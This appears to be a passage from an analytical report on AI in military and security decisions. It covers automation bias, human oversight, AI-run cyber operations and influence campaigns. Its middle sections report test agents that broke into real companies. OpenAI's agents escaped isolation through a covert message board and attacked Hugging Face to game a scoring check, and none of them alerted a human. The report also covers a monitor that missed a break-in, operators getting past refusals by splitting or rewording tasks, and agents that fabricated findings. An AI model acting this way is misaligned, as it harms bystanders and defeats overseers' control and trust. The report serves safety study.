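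The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The researchers interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the adviser's accuracy did not depend on the description, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. An army that overstated how well it had tested a system could mislead them.

Both experiments probably understate automation bias in one respect, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An operator who sees the machine's classification first has no answer of their own to defend. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission.

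They also didn't involve a language model that argues for its conclusions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little evidence about officers advised by such a model. The nearest comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an experiment in which human raters labelled material with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its verdict, reasoning and evidence cut their odds of giving the right label by 54%, compared with raters who had no help. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect. A persuasive explanation may therefore make a supervisor worse at catching the AI's errors. This is a serious problem for language models because their advice is so unstable.

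### What a reviewer catches

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets one through. If pressure or fatigue lowers that rate to 30%, seven get through.

Careful reviewers also object to sound recommendations. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of the 9,990 correct recommendations, about 100 of their objections will be mistaken and only 9 justified. Superiors will see that about 11 out of 12 objections were wrong and may press the reviewer to approve more, even though the reviewer is doing the job very well.

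When a machine becomes more accurate, its human reviewer may catch a smaller share of its errors, which can cancel much of the benefit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 10,000 recommendations and its reviewer catches 90% of them, so one gets through. The system then improves to one error in 10,000, but the reviewer, who now almost never sees an error, catches only 30%. On average 0.7 errors now get through, so a tenfold improvement in the machine has reduced uncaught errors by only 30%.

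All these figures hold only if the reviewer has a fair chance of catching any error, which is often not the case. If a sensor fails or an enemy plants false data, the machine and the reviewer may receive the same convincing but false information. Suppose six of the original ten errors are of this kind and nobody can detect them from the display.

| Review | Errors let through if reviewers can detect any error | Errors let through if six are undetectable |
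|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One reviewer who catches 90% of detectable errors | 1 | 6.4 |
| Two such reviewers, working separately | 0.1 | 6.04 |

A second reviewer looking at the same screen adds almost nothing in the last column, but a second source of data would help far more, as it did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear-armed states calculate the risk of an accidental launch using a method from civilian reactor safety. Analysts would start with an event such as an AI inventing a threat, then estimate the chance that safeguards fail, for example that backup systems miss the error or operators don't check the source data. The combined risk from all such events would have to stay below a limit such as one accidental launch in 10 million years. Without such a limit, they argue, promises to keep humans in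 the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

The method works only if each estimate takes account of the failures before it. Operators may miss errors that have already got past the backup systems far more often than they miss an average error, and multiplying average rates would then make a dangerous system look safe. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak at assessing human and organisational failures, and that states may be unable to estimate the risk with any confidence.

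### False confidence and human error

A supervisor can't correct for a machine's influence without knowing about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, considers such unnoticed influence a more complex and less understood danger than automated launch. He worries about systems that nobody regards as nuclear. A program might identify vehicles in satellite images, or a language model might summarise reports for an analyst. The results then go into an intelligence assessment that shapes the nuclear options, and by then everyone may have forgotten that AI was involved.

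A president who would have questioned a computer's conclusion may accept the same conclusion from a trusted general. Shanahan warns that there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (programs that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would help, but a president could not tell from a label such as "AI-assisted" which conclusion to doubt.

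The best argument against relying on human supervision is that people make terrible mistakes without any help from AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft, and trusting the system instead would have saved the passengers.

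Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, makes a similar case in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. He thinks using AI in early warning would only modestly increase the risk of false alarms compared with the existing semi-automated system. He also suggests that machine learning in image analysis could help prevent targeting errors like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Shanahan accepts that humans will always be "highly fallible" but denies that this makes AI the right answer in every case.

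The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew disregarded a correct one and shot down an airliner. A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would have prevented one disaster and made the other more likely. The case for AI is strongest when it checks a decision that a person has already made. Software could have interrupted the *Vincennes* crew to point out that the aircraft was climbing. If a warning like that is false, the crew loses only the time it takes to look again, whereas a wrong classification that a crew treats as an instruction to fire can kill people.

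### What real control would require

A supervisor needs enough time to check a recommendation as well as read it, but waiting for that check can make a weapon less effective. After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Some weapons can't work if they have to wait for a person to think, so their owners must either accept the machine's errors or not use it.

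**Independent information.** The supervisor needs a source that doesn't pass through the same sensors or software as the AI's information. Showing the supervisor evidence before the AI's verdict may also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw evidence but no AI verdict did not do significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

**Authority to refuse.** An organisation that wants justified objections must also tolerate mistaken ones, which outnumber them 11 to 1 in the example above. An officer who expects punishment for a wrong refusal but not for a wrong approval will approve.

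**Practice in refusing.** Real errors are too rare to keep reviewers in practice, so trainers have to plant false recommendations in exercises and routine work. The organisation could then also measure how many its reviewers catch, instead of assuming a figure. Participants at the roundtable wanted evaluators to test people and AI working together, not only the model. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, it still had not substantially lengthened the training.

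Most of these conditions depend on decisions made long before a crisis. An operator can't add a second sensor feed during an attack, for example. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. It calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

### Who gets the blame

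The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

The F-18 case fits this description. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to be ready, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

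In the Tornado case, by contrast, American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A British minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the British inquiry's contributory factors, which include the computer's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. This outcome was fairer to the operators, but it left nobody personally answerable for two deaths.

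Ding (2024) studied the Patriot and *Vincennes* disasters and two other cases, and found that software choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the risk of accidents. This complicates the claim that AEGIS worked correctly in 1988, since a system can identify an aircraft correctly and still present the information in a way that a crew under stress will misread.

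Commanders' choices also determine what an operator can do. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people in Gaza as targets, said that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this was probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set that level. A commander who accepts targets that are 90% likely to be correct accepts about ten wrong ones in every hundred at that level, before anyone reviews the list. To hold that commander responsible, investigators would need a record of who set the confidence level as well as who approved the strike.

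## Cyber operations run by AI agents

A Patriot crew could approve or stop shots one at a time, but an AI agent that breaks into a computer network may take thousands of actions over several days, and any of them can lead it to systems that nobody had in mind when the operation began.

Most cyber operations go through five stages. The operators in the table can be people or software.

| Stage | What the operators do | What a person has to decide |
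|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Pick an organisation and study its systems from outside | Whose network to attack, for what purpose, and what is off limits |
| Gain entry | Use a software flaw or a stolen password | Whether getting in is worth the risk of discovery |
| Move through the network | Go from the first machine to others and collect more passwords | Which machines belong to the target, and how far to go |
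| Act | Copy, alter or destroy data, or shut equipment down | Whether the effect is acceptable, including for bystanders |
| Stop | Withdraw and remove their code | When the goal is met, or no longer worth the harm |

Moving through the network is the hardest stage to plan because operators often don't learn what a machine connects to until they are inside it.

### Two programs that spread too far

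Software caused damage its makers didn't intend long before AI agents existed. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without disrupting anyone's work. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to block it by making their machines falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven when they did.

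Morris had underestimated how often the worm would query each machine. A machine queried 70 times would collect about ten extra copies, and each copy went on to query other machines. The load slowed computers to a halt. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, was a rough guess. The court put the cost at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, and the GAO estimated the total at $100,000 to $10 million.

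NotPetya did far more damage. The American and British governments say that Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It scrambled the data on each computer and demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the data back. It also spread by itself through company networks, so an office in Ukraine could infect a multinational's computers worldwide. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 PCs. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, and the White House put the total at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that the attackers did not control where it went, though they may have been willing to hurt any company that did business in Ukraine.

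Both programs followed fixed rules, so a careful engineer could have predicted much of this from the code. An AI agent is harder to predict because it chooses each step as it goes and looks for another route when one is blocked. Unlike a worm, though, it can also notice that something is wrong and stop.

### A spying campaign with people at the checkpoints

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a state-backed group giving cyber operations to AI. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group, which got into a handful of the organisations.

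Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, making several requests per second at its peak.

People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. People therefore supervised the campaign at a few checkpoints and very little in between.

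At those checkpoints the operators read Claude's own reports, which were often unreliable. Claude overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. A spy can test a password by trying it, but a commander who reads that a server belongs to an enemy headquarters rather than a hospital has no equally quick check. Anthropic considers these fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though they hinder an attacker who only wants to cause damage much less than one who needs accurate results.

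The persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and warning victims. It gave no monetary value for the stolen material, which included login details and system configurations.

### Agents that left their tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, usually with the safeguards against hacking switched off. In a common test called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 2026 several developers learned that their agents had broken into real organisations while trying to do this.

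Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed a much larger attack, described below. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, and a later search found a fourth. Every prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. None of the prompts listed which systems were off limits.

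Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models escaped. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes the Google case, which happened in May. Google did not disclose it for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). Meta confirmed its own case in August, CTV News reported.

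The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed a different kind of case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

| Agent | Mistaken belief or setting | What it did, and the known damage | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company shared the fictional target's name, and the agent assumed it was part of the exercise | Took passwords, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | Anthropic's review in July |
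| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated the real internet as a simulation | Published a booby-trapped package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the agent used one security firm's passwords to enter its database | The library removed the package after about an hour, and Anthropic's review in July found the cause |
| An Anthropic research model | Took the internet for a complete replica | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Anthropic's review in July |
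| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | The prompt wrongly said there was no internet access | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic's second search in August, seven months later |
| Google's Gemini | Unintended internet access | Entered three companies' systems, reportedly without taking data | Google confirmed a newspaper report in September |
| A Meta model | Unintended internet access | Exploited a flaw in an outside company's service | Meta confirmed a press report in August |
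| Agents in the UK test, including Claude Mythos 5 | Intended internet access, with some safety filters off | Took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations | The institute's security team saw unusual data transfers on 28 July |

Anthropic at first reached two of its three known victims, and neither had noticed anything. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026) that the developers had not watched the tests in real time and that she was surprised by how long they took to detect such behaviour.

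In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup and wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what the model said it believed. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Early in the original run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly on the grounds that the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

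Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that anything within reach was part of the task. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped on its own once it recognised that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. This was partly luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

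In a replica of a faulty test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were still willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Because the replica really was a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean for behavior on the real internet.

The company also checked whether its monitoring programs would have caught the original break-ins. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. One that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A persuasive explanation can evidently mislead an AI supervisor much as it misled the human raters described in the previous section.

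### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents began with tasks that agents could not complete. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program by using one specified flaw. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. In many of the programs, however, that flaw could not be used to break in. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

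OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and unable to communicate with each other, but they shared an internal store of software packages. They found a way to leave notes for each other in it, and then used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

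Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the required flaw. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and broke in, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could get around the check they expected.

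Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They got from one machine to high-level access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was out of bounds. One did so and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access, because that would be manipulating a person, even though the email would have been sent from a computer the agents had hacked. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. These counts are approximate. The records were so long that METR relied on AI to read most of them, and the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack.

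OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained full control of it. The company took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

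Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its agents until 20 July, after a new alert inside its network.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace passwords and bring in outside investigators, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt part of its research network and stopped training and running the research model behind most of the activity. METR's six days of work alone used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

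### Limits that did not hold

In all the test cases, agents pursued a task past a limit that people thought was fixed. The developers had assumed some of those limits without stating them. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the permitted systems. But OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about which flaw to use, and hundreds of them worked hard to get around it.

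Isolation from the internet would have prevented the break-ins in Irregular's tests. But isolation is hard to achieve. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and still found a way out through a tool they needed for their work. Isolation is also not an option when the work requires a connection, as in the British test. AISI is now restricting where agents can connect and adding monitoring that should block a malicious agent before it reaches an outside system, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

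Persistence made matters worse. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if their task was hard and if they had longer to work on it. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a broken tool or missing access, which is useful up to a point. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned exercise. Excessive diligence did the damage, and a commander may overlook this if he reads the reports for evidence of rebellion, since they contain very little.

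### The same failure in a military operation

Suppose a commander orders an agent to cut the power to an enemy radar station for two hours. The agent can't get into the substation that supplies the station, but it can get into the regional control centre, or into a maintenance company that serves several countries. Either route would turn off the radar, along with hospitals and water pumps, perhaps in a neutral state, and the agent would still have done what the order said. If the radar had its own generator, no blackout would turn it off, but the agent might keep widening the blackout to try.

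People also make such mistakes, as NotPetya shows. But a human team that finds itself inside a foreign maintenance company's network will usually have time to ask for instructions, and someone on the team may refuse to go on, whereas an agent that treats everything within reach as permitted would not ask.

The danger in a rival's command network is escalation. METR had AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack at its busiest, and 66 showed a general interest in acquiring passwords or shared infrastructure. An agent sent only to read messages might likewise gather the means to shut the network down. The victim would see an intruder able to disable its command system and could not know that nobody had ordered this. Some command systems may also serve nuclear forces, a danger covered in the section on how errors spread.

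The rival might ask whether the attack was deliberate, and the attacking government might not know it had happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in that began on 11 July. A government in that position could deny an attack in good faith, then look as if it had lied when the evidence came out.

The test cases may exaggerate the risk, because the developers had switched off their usual safeguards. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it gives to customers made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. Some of that protection would carry over to military use, since an armed force can also write careful instructions and have a second program check each action against a list of permitted targets. But it couldn't use filters that block hacking, because they would block the mission, and it couldn't isolate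 the agent from the outside world, because the agent has to reach the enemy's network. In these two respects, a military operation is closer to the tests that went wrong than to a customer's use of the same model.

### What the need for speed justifies

Supporters of autonomy in cyber operations have a strong argument that defenders need it to respond in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a criminal's agents stole thousands of login details in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and a defender who waits until Monday to respond to an attack like that will lose.

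Hugging Face's own response is good evidence for the argument. Its AI separated real signals from the daily noise and flagged the intrusion. Other agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours; this would normally have taken the company days. Hugging Face tried commercial models for the work, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it had to run a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Filters that can't distinguish defenders from attackers weaken the defence, and Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

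AI can also find software flaws before attackers do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, so that they could secure important software. *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed with a version of its own AI for defenders of critical infrastructure.

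These arguments support some kinds of delegation much better than others.

| Task | Likely mistake | Should AI act without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts and analysing records | Misses an attack or invents one | Yes, if people can check its conclusions against the records |
| Searching one's own software for flaws | The agent leaves the system it is testing | Yes, on an isolated copy under live monitoring |
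| Installing repairs | The repair breaks something that worked | Yes for office software that can be restored, no for a power plant or hospital |
| Cutting off a machine or password | Locks out legitimate users | Yes for a laptop, rarely for equipment that people's safety depends on |
| Attacking the intruder's network | Hits a bystander | No |

A small error rate can be harmless in one place and serious in another. Suppose a program wrongly cuts off one machine in 10,000 each day. At a company with 10,000 laptops, this would inconvenience one employee a day. A grid operator with 500 substations would lose contact with one about every 20 days, even if no one attacked it.

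Striking back quickly has little advantage over striking back later, because a counter-attack does not restore stolen data or rebuild a machine. The defender also has to identify the attacker, which takes longer than noticing the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran some of their operations from a computer they had hacked, which a customer of another company was renting. An automatic counter-attack could easily have hit that customer.

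Speed also gives an attacker little reason to remove people from a planned operation, since the attacker chooses when it starts. In Anthropic's examples from the Chinese campaign, human review took between two and 20 minutes for every one to six hours of Claude's work. Removing the reviewers would have saved roughly 3% to 6% of the time. A military operation against a power grid could allow time for much longer reviews, and reviewers would need that time to check anything beyond the agent's own account.

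## Influence campaigns run by AI agents

AI writes propaganda easily, so the hard parts of an influence campaign are finding an audience and measuring whether the campaign works. An agent running a campaign can count views and replies but cannot observe whether anyone has changed their mind, whereas a hacker's agent can detect whether it has got into a network.

### Which steps AI performs

Campaign operators pick an audience, create accounts, write messages, measure the response and adjust. The best evidence on who does each step comes from AI companies that caught customers misusing their products, especially Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

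| Step | What AI does in documented campaigns | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an audience | Sorts voters or users by place, views and grievances | Choose the aim and the target |
| Create accounts | Writes profiles and the software that runs them | Supervise the network |
| Write messages | Writes, translates and illustrates them | Set the line and edit important pieces |
| Measure the response | Builds dashboards that count views and likes | Judge whether the figures mean anything |
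| Adjust | Rewrites posts and sometimes decides how accounts engage | Change the aim, or stop |

A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia used AI in most of these steps. According to Anthropic, operators linked to an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build software that profiled voters in all 222 constituencies from census and electoral data. The platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and made each one behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it. Claude refused some requests, and the operators reworded them to keep building. In a case from 2025, Claude made tactical decisions about how more than 100 fake accounts should engage with other users, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

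State campaigns can still need many people. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports described covert operations with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal did little to hinder the operators, since they also ran Chinese models on their own machines.

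Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of whether models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. The company's latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though they would still have needed substantial human direction. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, the model working alone could not effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate the delivery of messages, or manipulate people at scale. Anthropic has released stronger models since the April 2026 test, so these limits may already be out of date.

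### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. In the average condition, AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

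Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. Of the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, 81% were rated accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The settings they estimated to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims made under those settings were inaccurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information didn't increase its effect. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce more and more facts runs short of true ones.

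A second series of experiments compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers in each of the three skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
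|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI probably beat the debaters because it was fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Limited to human speed and length, AI made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

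When 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would therefore have to keep talking to people if it needed a lasting change of opinion, but not if it needed only a single act on a single day, such as a soldier leaving his post.

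These participants were paid volunteers, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few strangers on the internet will give a propagandist that long.

### Accounts that act together

A campaign can also use many accounts that seem to have reached the same view independently. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would organise this without being told how to coordinate. The simulated platform had 50 users, all language models, ten of which had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag.

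When these ten agents were told only their goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. Random choice among the other 49 accounts would have given about 18%, assuming that every account posted equally often. The share of re-shares within the team rose to 96% when the researchers told the agents who their teammates were, and was 94% when the agents also met regularly to vote on a strategy. Telling the agents who their teammates were was thus nearly as effective as having them plan together, so an investigator who looks for orders passing between accounts may find none.

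Ordinary users re-shared each of the ten agents' posts an average of 0.75 times in the first setting and 1.19 times in the third, but the agents' audience became no more diverse. The researchers ran each setting only three times, and the "public" consisted of language models, so the experiment is better evidence about how agents cooperate than about whether people would follow them. The same limit applies to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes much larger simulations, with up to 100,000 agents and a hidden manager that directs the campaign's accounts. Olejnik and colleagues state that their measure does not estimate real-world persuasion. They built the system to trace each message from the account that posted it to the simulated users who saw it, which outside researchers can seldom do on a real platform.

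Real networks still expose themselves through careless mistakes. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one operator, who had Claude rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. One clue was that the sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents that vary their wording and timing would leave fewer such clues.

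### What documented campaigns have achieved

The most ambitious claims come from leaked papers of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that the papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that follows public debates, profiles users and produces tailored replies. The company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts while countering opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law, recommended messages for Taiwan's 2024 election, and claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building a bot network. The papers do not make clear how well its campaigns worked or whether the system ever created and spread propaganda automatically.

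The Record contrasts GoLaxy's personas, each made for a single target, with older campaigns aimed at broad types such as retirees in Florida. The persuasion experiments suggest that this precision is less useful than it sounds, because tailoring messages made them only slightly more persuasive. Precision might still help a campaign find the right people.

AI companies often rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A 1 means the activity stays on one platform and does not spread, and a 4 means mainstream media have carried the material. The table includes cases from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

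| Campaign | Reach that investigators found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin posts against US data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Malaysian election platform | Millions of views on the operators' own dashboards, which nobody has verified | 2 |
| Russian-run promotion of a supposed think tank | Few views for most posts; related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
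| Fake news for rural Bangladesh, from one man with 29 Claude accounts | Matching videos on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| Comments linked to Rybar, a Russian network | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per post | High 3 |
| Russian-origin articles by an apparently invented scholar | Several African news sites published them; the largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers | Low 4 |

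The Rybar case shows most clearly that having an audience matters far more than having a slightly better writer. An operator had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most successful appeared on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful on one with 827. Reach varied about 2,600-fold across these posts, whereas AI's persuasive effect in the experiments was only about one and a half times that of elite debaters.

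Sceptics can also point to Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that it had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame this partly on the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes. Brett Benson, one of the researchers who revealed the GoLaxy papers, likewise told Vanderbilt University (2025) that the old limits of cost, scale and labour "no longer apply". That is probably true of producing content, but attention is still scarce, and a thousand new accounts without followers attract little of it.

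The sceptical case is strong for mass opinion, but companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and ratings measure how far material spread, not what readers came to believe. Some users of AI also already have an audience. Anthropic found staff and contractors of Russian state media using Claude to write material for the outlets, including text for live television, but could not tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude.

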